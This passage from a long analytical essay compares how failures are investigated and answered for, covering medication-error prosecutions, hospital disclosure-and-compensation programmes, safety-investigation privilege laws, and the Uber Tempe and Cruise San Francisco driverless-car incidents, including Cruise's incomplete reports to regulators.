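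Nursing and patient-safety bodies condemned the verdict. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which collects reports of drug errors, called it "a travesty of justice" in *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*. In a separate statement, ISMP argued that hospitals cannot fix the causes of errors that nobody reports. The American Nurses Association warned of a "dangerous precedent". Bruce Lambert, a patient-safety researcher quoted by Advisory Board (2022), predicted that nurses and doctors would stop reporting medication errors and that nurses would leave the profession. The case could plausibly discourage reporting, because Vaught told her colleagues what she had done and then lost her job, lost her licence and was convicted.

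British doctors had a similar dispute after Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy, died at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011. A jury convicted Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee who had treated him, of gross negligence manslaughter, although the unit was short of senior doctors that day and a computer failure had delayed test results. She was struck off the medical register in 2018 but won her place back on appeal later that year. Trainee doctors in Britain write reflections on their own mistakes, and many believed, mostly wrongly, that prosecutors had used hers against her. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said the jury never saw the reflections in her training portfolio. The General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, said it would not ask for such notes in its investigations, but courts could still demand them, so doctors had some reason to write less candidly.

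Most of the evidence on Vaught's case concerns what nurses feared or intended. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital, recruiting them in the months after the verdict. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Some would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order until it was in the computer, even if the patient had to wait. These accounts show how the conviction could change behaviour, but interviews with eight volunteers cannot establish how often it did, and the researchers did not count error reports.

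Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, points out that nurses were already afraid before the trial. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a survey of nurses in Washington State, taken after a fatal error there about a decade earlier. Half thought their employer would hold an error against them, and close to a third hesitated to report one. Any effect of the conviction would have added to this existing fear.

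The few figures on actual reporting show an increase. A year after the verdict, two large health systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's Hospital Review that their staff were reporting more errors (*What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*). Hackensack said that staff had more time to file reports as Covid-19 receded. It had also made its reporting software easier to use and begun rewarding people who reported near misses. Cleveland Clinic partly credited its just-culture policy. Neither system is in Tennessee, and hospitals whose reporting had fallen would have had little reason to say so.

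These figures make a nationwide collapse in reporting less likely, but they cannot rule out a smaller drop in reports of serious errors, which matter most. A nurse may report a near miss that earns her praise and still hide a serious error that only she knows about. A better test would compare reports of serious errors before and after the verdict, in Tennessee and elsewhere, and check them against patients' records to find errors that staff did not report.

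In 2024 Kentucky's legislators voted unanimously, without waiting for such a test, to give health workers immunity from criminal charges for mistakes at work. The exceptions include wilful and malicious acts.

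## Hospitals that disclose errors and offer compensation

When Vanderbilt University Medical Center settled with Charlene Murphey's family, the terms barred them from discussing her death in public. By then, some American hospitals had spent more than fifteen years trying the opposite approach of telling patients about errors and offering compensation, ideally before anyone sued. The best-known version began at the University of Michigan Health System in 2001. Hospitals that copied it usually call it a communication-and-resolution programme.

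### The Michigan model

Before 2001, Michigan treated a request for compensation as a legal dispute. It usually gave the claim to a defence lawyer, and a committee later advised on whether to settle or go to trial. Under the new system, the hospital first investigates whether its care was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) describes a process that starts when an employee, a patient, a relative or a patient's lawyer reports an injury. A risk manager with clinical experience leads the investigation and talks to the patient as the facts emerge. If the investigators find an error, the hospital admits fault and offers compensation. If they find none, it explains why and defends itself in court if necessary. By 2003 the hospital had also linked these investigations to its safety work, so the findings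 could lead to changes in care.

Michigan generally settles claims in the hospital's name. Its doctors and nurses therefore rarely appear in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that includes malpractice payments, although the hospital keeps a full claims history for each of them. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that doctors elsewhere might be less willing to settle without this arrangement. Like a blameless postmortem, the arrangement avoids publicly blaming employees, but the hospital also accepts responsibility towards the patient.

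The researchers examined 1,131 claims made between July 1995 and September 2007 to see what happened to claims and costs. The table's figures for time and the share of claims paid compare the periods before and after July 2001, when the programme began. For the other rows, the "after" period starts in February 2003, when the programme was fully running.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
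| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Payments to patients, per $1,000 of hospital revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 |
| Legal costs, per $1,000 of hospital revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 |
| Share of closed claims that led to payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Some doctors and risk managers worried that admitting an error would let patients demand any sum they liked. That did not happen at Michigan, but the study cannot show that disclosing errors caused the savings, because it had no comparison group. The state legislature had capped some damages in 1994 and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across the state for much of the period. The hospital's actuaries, using its earlier record and outside trends, had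 expected claims to hold steady. The actual rate was more than 25% below their forecast, which suggests that something at the hospital made a difference, though a forecast is weaker evidence than a control group. The hospital also insures itself and employs nearly all of its doctors, so it could admit fault without first persuading an outside insurer. One of the study's authors worked in the hospital's risk management department.

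Nearly nine-tenths of the saving in the table came from lower payments to patients, and the rest from lower legal costs. The hospital paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 a year afterwards. The researchers left out claims under $5,000 from patients without a lawyer, but there were only 33 of those in twelve years, too few to explain the drop. They suggest that fewer patients may have been injured, or that an honest explanation may have satisfied some who would otherwise have sued. The hospital had also stopped paying weak claims just to close them. But they acknowledge that the programme may not always get compensation to injured patients, and that the drop could raise doubts about whether staff disclose every error. They could not settle this, partly because the hospital did not record whether a claim had started with the patient or with its own disclosure.

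Staff kept reporting problems after the hospital began telling patients what it found. Reports to risk management rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. The programme may not have caused much of the increase, because reports had already been rising, from 360 in 1998, and the total includes minor concerns as well as injuries. But the figures do count against the fear that staff will report less if the hospital is open with patients.

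### Results at other hospitals

A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, started a similar programme before Michigan did. Nine years later, its total malpractice payments had moved from the top quarter of its peer group to the bottom quarter. Erlanger Health System in Tennessee began a programme in 2009, and the American Association for Physician Leadership reports that annual claims there fell by 66% and defence costs by 51%. These are also before-and-after results, and hospitals with disappointing figures have less reason to publish them.

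Stronger evidence comes from Massachusetts. Under a programme called CARe (Communication, Apology, and Resolution), a serious injury prompts an internal investigation. If the hospital concludes that negligence caused the harm, it refers the case to its insurer and then meets the patient, who may bring a lawyer. The hospital can explain, apologise, cancel medical bills and offer money. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted CARe with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital's liability trends worsened. This result is much weaker than Michigan's, but the comparison hospitals make it more believable. It supports the claim that hospitals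 can be open without a financial penalty, and gives less support to the idea that openness saves a lot of money.

An earlier study of the same programme, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), followed 989 events at six hospitals from 2013 to 2015. Only 5% led to claims or lawsuits, and 91% did not meet the programme's criteria for compensation. The second figure may be high because many medical injuries happen despite good care, but the hospitals and their insurers applied the criteria to their own cases. When the programme did pay, the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead* contrasts this with about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits nationally in 2015. Patients who win in court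 have probably suffered worse injuries on average, so the gap does not show whether the hospitals' payments were fair.

Attempts to spread the model have often stalled. AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare quality, funded four projects that trained staff in disclosure and tried to set up programmes loosely based on Michigan's.

Five teaching hospitals in New York tried disclosing errors and offering compensation. In the first 125 cases, staff explained the reason for the harm in 88% and expressed sympathy in 64%, but they apologised and accepted responsibility in only 13%. The hospitals judged that 30 of the cases had every element of negligence. Of those 30, they thought compensation was appropriate in nine and a waiver of bills in twelve. Staff worried that an apology could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, since New York law did not protect it. They also feared that negotiating with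 patients who had no lawyer might look coercive.

The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago did better. After it introduced its programme in 2006, claims and legal costs fell, and its malpractice fund went from a $30 million deficit to a $40 million surplus. But when the project tried to repeat this at ten community hospitals, it produced no outcome data. Risk managers there were already busy and had no extra money for the work. The Texas hospitals received training but never got their programmes running. In Washington State, the project collected only 30 cases, because managers used the new process selectively and some waited for an "ideal" case. Doctors there worried that the state medical board would punish them for admitting an error.

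These failures matter because the successful hospitals were mostly large institutions that insure themselves. In a community hospital, the doctor and the hospital often have different insurers, and each insurer gains if the other pays. A company that depends on suppliers and outside insurers would face a similar problem.

More than 200 American hospitals and health organisations had adopted some form of the model by 2019, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the Massachusetts study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She warned that hospitals might follow the model selectively, or claim to be transparent while slanting what they reveal. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), who both support the model, write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that few organisations have made the process highly reliable. The agency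 that runs Medicare now requires hospitals to state whether they have an evidence-based programme. This puts some pressure on hospitals, although they can have a programme and seldom use it.

### What the law lets patients learn

Medicine also has laws that separate learning from punishment, and they sometimes keep the most useful document from the person who was hurt. The main US law is the *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*. A hospital can prepare reports and analyses for an outside "patient safety organisation", which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The Act protects this material, including root cause analyses. Patients cannot obtain it through a subpoena or a freedom-of-information request, and neither courts nor professional disciplinary bodies can use it as evidence. A narrow exception allows its use in a criminal trial if a judge first examines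 it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing an employee for making such a report in good faith. This protection does not cover the error itself, so a hospital could still dismiss a nurse in Vaught's position for giving the wrong drug.

The protection does not cover medical records, bills or anything the hospital must record under other laws, all of which remain available to patients. Whether a document is protected can depend on why someone wrote it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2016) gives the example of written witness accounts, which are not protected under the Act if a hospital collects them to prepare for a possible claim, but can be if it collects them solely for a patient safety organisation. The witnesses may still testify about what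 they saw. A hospital therefore cannot hide facts by sending them to a safety organisation, but it can keep its own reasoning about the causes private. That reasoning may matter most to a patient trying to prove that managers tolerated a known danger.

HHS describes the Act as part of a larger system in which protected reports help people learn from errors while regulators and courts provide accountability. This works only if regulators and courts do their part, and at Vanderbilt, regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip.

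England protects what people tell its national investigators, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The *Health and Care Act 2022* forbids HSSIB to disclose protected material, with some exceptions, and HSSIB calls this a "safe space". Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material commits an offence. In the consultation that proposed the plan, the UK government argued that staff would speak freely if investigators only rarely passed on what they said, and compared the plan to the rules for air accident investigations. Unlike an American patient safety organisation, HSSIB does not have to rely on volunteers. It can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak, according to HSSIB's *Self-harm risk of patients under continuous observation in hospital wards*.

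HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists the exceptions, which cover serious and continuing safety risks, High Court orders, and certain investigations and prosecutions. HSSIB can also publish protected material in its final report if it decides the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of discouraging future witnesses. It cannot use the report to assign blame or liability, or name the staff involved without their consent.

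Some families have found this hard to accept. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, an article by a lawyer who acts for patients, describes a client who asked for documents held by HSSIB's predecessor shortly before the Act passed. The lawyer thinks the client had an arguable right to them then, which the Act has since removed. The firm has an interest in obtaining such documents, but the restriction does disadvantage the person with the strongest reason to know what happened. AvMA, a charity for patients harmed by medical care, points out that families can still use the NHS complaints process and the hospital's own investigation.

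The British government recently planned to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. Staff would have been confiding in an organisation that can penalise their employer. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet now refers to preserving HSSIB's current legal status.

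Safe space would leave patients in a weak position without a separate duty to inform them. England's statutory duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell the patient or family after a serious safety incident, give a truthful account of what they know and apologise. It does not require them to pay compensation. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is an accreditation rule. According to *The power and pain of words*, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has required them since 2001 to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including unanticipated ones.

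| Arrangement | What the patient can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US privilege | Medical records, other required records, and what witnesses say in court | The hospital's root cause analysis and statements written for a patient safety organisation |
| English safe space | HSSIB's published findings, and the results of complaints and local investigations | What staff told HSSIB, unless an exception applies |
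| English duty of candour | That a serious incident happened, and the provider's account of it | HSSIB's protected material, and anything the provider leaves out |
| Michigan model | The hospital's conclusions about its care and its reasons for them | Whatever the hospital fails to find or chooses not to reveal |

Victoria, in Australia, has also made candour a legal duty. Benjamin and Gallagher cite a study there that found the law made disclosure more reliable, but that hospitals struggled to apply rigid requirements to complicated cases. They worry that a legal mandate encourages staff to treat disclosure as a formality. This concern is fair, but the New York hospitals, which were free to choose, mostly left out the admission of responsibility.

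### Whether the reviews prevent repeats

Hospitals justify both confidential analysis and open disclosure partly by arguing that investigating an error makes the next one less likely. The usual method is root cause analysis, and its value depends on the corrective actions it produces. Safety specialists call an action weak if it relies on people remembering to be careful, as training, reminders and new policies do, and strong if it changes the equipment or the task so that the error becomes difficult or impossible. In Vanderbilt's plan of correction, a new on-screen warning was weak, since Vaught had already gone past one warning. Making nurses type "PARA" to find a paralysing drug was stronger, because nobody looking for Versed would type it.

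Research on disclosure programmes provides much more evidence about lawsuits than about repeated errors. The Chicago hospital carried out more root cause analyses after its programme began, and patients made fewer claims, but neither figure measures injuries. A hospital could complete twice as many analyses, respond to each with a reminder to staff, and continue harming patients in the same way. Claims could also fall because patients appreciated an apology.

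Another AHRQ-funded project came closer to measuring harm. Five hospitals run by Ascension Health adopted a standard response to shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. They also trained staff in root cause analysis and disclosure. Serious events of this kind fell from 14 to 7 per 1,000 births, while reports of all unexpected events in labour and delivery nearly doubled. The rise in reporting makes it less likely that staff were hiding problems. However, the project had no comparison hospitals, and AHRQ's evaluators did not have strong confidence in the results. Even if the improvement was real, it may have come from the new procedure and the training, with the reviews contributing little.

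A separate project led by Fairview Health Services did use comparison hospitals. Fourteen maternity units introduced teamwork training and standard sets of precautions. On one measure of harm, they improved while the eight comparison hospitals got worse, but there was no detectable difference on three others. The units were applying known good practice rather than responding to root cause analyses, so the project provides little evidence about reviews. But it does show that a promising safety measure can look much less impressive when its results are compared with those of a control group.

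Supporters of the Michigan model accept that its benefit to patient safety is unproven. In her 2019 review on Jotwell, Engstrom quoted specialists who called the link between these programmes and patient safety "largely theoretical". In 2026, Benjamin and Gallagher still listed "actually improve patient safety" among the things the programmes need to do.

Hospitals could test the link more directly by recording whether each corrective action was weak or strong and whether staff completed it, then counting injuries of the same type in their own and similar hospitals over the following years. Confidentiality need not prevent this, because the 2005 Act allows hospitals to share protected analyses with researchers on projects the health department has approved.

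### Explanation, payment and repair

An internal postmortem usually explains what went wrong and what will be fixed, but doesn't cover compensation. CrowdStrike published a root cause analysis and a list of fixes, but Delta sued over its losses. Michigan uses one investigation for explanation, fixes and compensation. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* says this requires the hospital to judge whether its care was good enough, instead of judging its chances in court, as hospitals traditionally have. Once it has answered that honestly, it knows what to tell the patient, whether it owes money and what to fix.

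Combining disclosure with an offer of compensation also gives the patient some power over the explanation. A patient who doubts the hospital's account can refuse the offer and sue, while someone reading a company's postmortem can only decide whether to believe it. A hospital that plans to deny fault therefore has a reason to investigate carefully. But the hospital still judges its own conduct, and a patient who trusts a mistaken denial may never find out that it was wrong. Involving families in the investigation would help. In interviews for the Texas project, most of the 72 patients and relatives who had experienced harm wanted to take part in the hospital's analysis. Most had no intention of suing, but some felt that a lawsuit was the only reliable way to find out what had happened.

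Under the Michigan model, hospitals promise an explanation to the patient but not to the public. Payment can even make public disclosure less likely, as it did in Murphey's case. The Texas researchers examined 124 ordinary malpractice settlements at the state university's hospitals and found nondisclosure agreements in 89% of them.

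## Two driverless-car collisions: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

A hospital that discloses an error still investigates itself, but an outside body can investigate a serious transport accident in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. The fullest public account of what Cruise did next came from a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired.

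### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB gathers evidence, determines a "probable cause" and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone or order a company to change, and it does not assign fault or legal liability. Its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), opens with the agency's rules, which describe an investigation as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". The organisations involved take part in the investigation. In the Tempe case, Uber, Arizona's transport department and Volvo, which built the car, were all formal parties, and Uber gave investigators the car's sensor data and camera footage.

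Federal law forbids the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over that accident. A company can therefore cooperate with the NTSB without contributing to official conclusions that a plaintiff could read to a jury. Plaintiffs can still gather their own evidence and use the separate factual reports that NTSB investigators write. The ban does not mention criminal trials.

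The NTSB's conclusions are public, unlike a hospital's protected root cause analysis. The agency also released more than 400 pages of supporting documents on the Tempe crash before it voted on the cause, according to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car*. This combination of openness and limited legal use partly explains why some people want a similar body for AI failures. Like a blameless postmortem, the report names neither Herzberg nor the car's operator, but its writers do not work for the company and can trace the causes as far up as they go.

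### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The approaching car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks but had not designed the software to account for them.

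The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers did not want the car to brake violently for false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

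The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo believed that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but an independent track test also found that the car would stop in time or slow significantly. Uber had tested on public roads without solving the conflict between the two systems. It solved it after the crash by moving its radar to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

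That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car footage showed her looking down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard.

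Vasquez told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the footage and the tablet's data contradicted her. The case for shielding people so that they speak candidly is weaker when a machine has recorded what they did. However, the car's cameras could not show why managers had left Vasquez to do the job alone.

Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors could have checked the footage for operators using phones, but rarely did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in safety management.

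Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, applied the same term to Uber's managers, who had removed the second operator from the cars when the tests seemed to be going well.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had affected her judgement. This ranking is somewhat at odds with the agency's own analysis that Uber should have expected inattention and guarded against it. Most people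 are likely to remember the probable cause better than the contributing factors, so the report can lead them to blame the operator even though the NTSB doesn't assign blame.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The Maricopa County prosecutor passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because his office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving detailed reasons. The NTSB had already revealed in a preliminary report that the emergency braking was off, but it published its conclusions about Uber's safety culture eight months after her decision.

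Vasquez's case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge her when the NTSB released its documents that November, Fox Business reported. They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona eight days after the crash but faced no criminal penalty.

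Prosecutors would have found it hard to convict Uber even with the NTSB's full report, because Uber's failings came from several separate decisions about software, staffing and supervision. None of these was as plainly wrong as watching television at the wheel.

People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, however, protects the technology, by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Dobbe draws on her work when he warns about rules that require human oversight of AI.

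It is hard to argue that Vasquez had little control. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she broke a rule against using phones for more than half an hour. RaDonda Vaught, the Vanderbilt nurse, seems to have believed she was holding the right drug, but Vasquez must have known she was not watching the road. A just-culture policy might not have protected Vasquez.

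On the other hand, Uber had given Vasquez a task that people are known to do badly. Research had shown for decades that people's attention drifts when an automated system seldom fails, and Uber had caught 18 of its operators using phones even though it rarely checked. Replacing Vasquez with someone more conscientious might have saved Herzberg that night, but it would have left the same danger in Uber's other cars.

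Elish's idea is more convincing as an explanation of why the blame stopped with Vasquez. She deserved some of it, but she was the only person prosecutors charged. Nobody was charged for disabling the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removing the second operator or leaving the camera footage unwatched. A prosecutor or regulator could in principle have pursued both Vasquez and Uber.

### What Cruise told regulators

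On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The boards of Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January. The report shows that an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had dragged the woman, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Senior leaders discussed it three hours later. More than 100 employees had received the information before Cruise briefed its regulators that day. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel,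 considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly".

Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer any questions about it, but not to bring it up themselves. This approach depended on officials seeing the end of the video clearly, and several did not.

The main regulators were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally, and two Californian agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides in them. The table summarises the contacts described in Cruise's published review.

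| Officials | What Cruise showed them on 3 October | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nobody discussed it |
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, and that an engineer once paused after the impact and did not restart | Nothing in the meeting, but Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped | Nothing from Cruise that day, and Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
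| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times, without problems | They saw the car move again and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |
| CPUC | No video: a Cruise employee said he offered it, but the CPUC's analyst said he did not | Nothing in the phone call, and Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. Since 2021, the agency has required developers of automated cars to describe what happened before, during and after certain crashes. A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report, which left out the dragging, and later said he had not known about it. He sent the draft for approval to three people, including Fenrick, and they discussed other changes but not this omission. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. The company added the dragging in a third report on 3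 November, after General Motors had urged it to and the DMV had suspended its permit.

Cruise's press staff falsely told journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. They kept saying this into the afternoon of 3 October, when senior members of the team knew that the car had moved. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the initial collision. Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging, and Cruise decided not to answer.

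### A review by the company's lawyers

Companies often hire an outside law firm to investigate a scandal. The firm can be more independent than an internal team, but the company sets the questions and pays for the work. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, usually lets the company decide whether to publish the results. Quinn Emanuel marked its report privileged. Cruise released it on 25 January 2024, but a CPUC judge had already ordered the company to file a copy by the end of the month, so the release was not entirely voluntary.

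The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed "poor leadership", mistakes of judgement, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Many of its findings concern how Cruise organised its response. More than 200 people were in the online "war room", different employees attended each briefing, and nobody was in overall charge.

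Unlike most blameless postmortems, the report also names executives and describes what they did:

- Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, insisted on approving what the press would see. He and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided not to ground the cars when engineers raised the question.
- Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, attended the DMV briefing without knowing about the dragging, by his own account.
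- David Estrada, the head of government affairs, proposed showing regulators a short clip that made the Nissan's fault clear before showing them the full scene. He also emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging.

The report does not name the paralegal. Although it names Matt Wood, the engineer whose internet connection failed, it says the duty to inform regulators belonged mainly to senior lawyers and government affairs staff. This is a better division of responsibility than in company reviews such as GitLab's, where the inquiry did not extend to management.

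The report was less useful on other questions. Its remit excluded the safety of the cars, although an engineering firm, Exponent, separately analysed the collision. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, so it judged disputed meetings mostly from the memories and messages of Cruise's staff. General Motors, which owned about 79% of Cruise, was also Quinn Emanuel's client. The report accepts that Cruise ran largely independently of General Motors, which it presents mainly as pressing for a fuller report to NHTSA.

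Most of the leaders the firm criticised had also left by the time its findings came out. Vogt resigned in November 2023. In December, Cruise dismissed nine others, including West, Bleich and Estrada. In all, 11 people involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left. The executives faced real consequences, but a company risks little by publishing criticism of people who no longer work there.

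Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. In the blog post announcing the report, Cruise described the dragging openly but still wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck her.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

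Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It reasonably argued that Cruise was unlikely to have planned a cover-up, because the company sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of the meeting and repeatedly played it to city officials, who could easily have told the state.

But the firm also collected evidence to the contrary. Two employees reported hearing that a colleague had felt relieved after the DMV briefing, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Before the NHTSA meeting, staff had written an answer to a likely question about why the car moved. Afterwards they marked the topic "not discussed", so they had reason to know that the agency might have missed it. Even if they had planned to be open that morning, they did not correct the omission when they had the chance soon afterwards.

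The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, and that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 over the cover-up allegations, which carried a possible fine of up to $1.5 million. The CPUC eventually approved a penalty of $112,500.

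NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for reports that left out the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Two months later, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a criminal charge against the company for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise admitted the offence, agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company meets their conditions. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the agreement would last three years. Cruise also had to cooperate with government inquiries, set up a safety compliance programme and send prosecutors annual reports, according to RetailWire's *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting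 False Report* (2024).

Ten months after publishing a review that found no proof of an intent to mislead, Cruise had therefore admitted to a crime that requires intent. The two are perhaps compatible, since Quinn Emanuel based its finding on the evidence "to date", and a company may admit an offence partly to avoid a trial. But readers who trusted the review's conclusion would have judged Cruise too generously on the most serious question. The review's evidence was more useful than its conclusion, because the published times, messages and conflicting memories allowed readers to doubt that conclusion.

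### Why the punishments fell where they did

Uber's car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the worst failures were in how the company had designed and supervised its tests. Prosecutors nevertheless cleared Uber and punished a low-ranking employee, the car's safety driver. In San Francisco, a Cruise car injured a woman whom another driver had already hit, and prosecutors did charge the company.

Part of the explanation is that the law set a clear standard for reporting but not for testing. The NTSB found that no federal safety standards for automated driving systems existed in 2018. Developers could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, and Arizona did not review their plans before testing began. Uber broke no specific rule when it removed the second operator. Vasquez was in the driver's seat, where ordinary criminal law applied to her. By 2023 NHTSA's reporting order was in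 force, and officials could compare Cruise's written report with a video to show that the company had broken the order.

Uber also gave the NTSB extensive data, whereas Cruise's regulators had to discover a central fact for themselves. It is unclear whether candour protected Uber or would have protected Cruise. Polk did not say that Uber's cooperation had influenced her, and Cruise might well have lost its permit even if it had been open, since the DMV's first reason for suspending the permit was the car's behaviour.

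The victims' compensation did not depend on any of these findings. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms within two weeks of her death, long before the NTSB determined a cause. Cruise reportedly paid the woman in San Francisco between $8 million and $12 million, several times its total fines.

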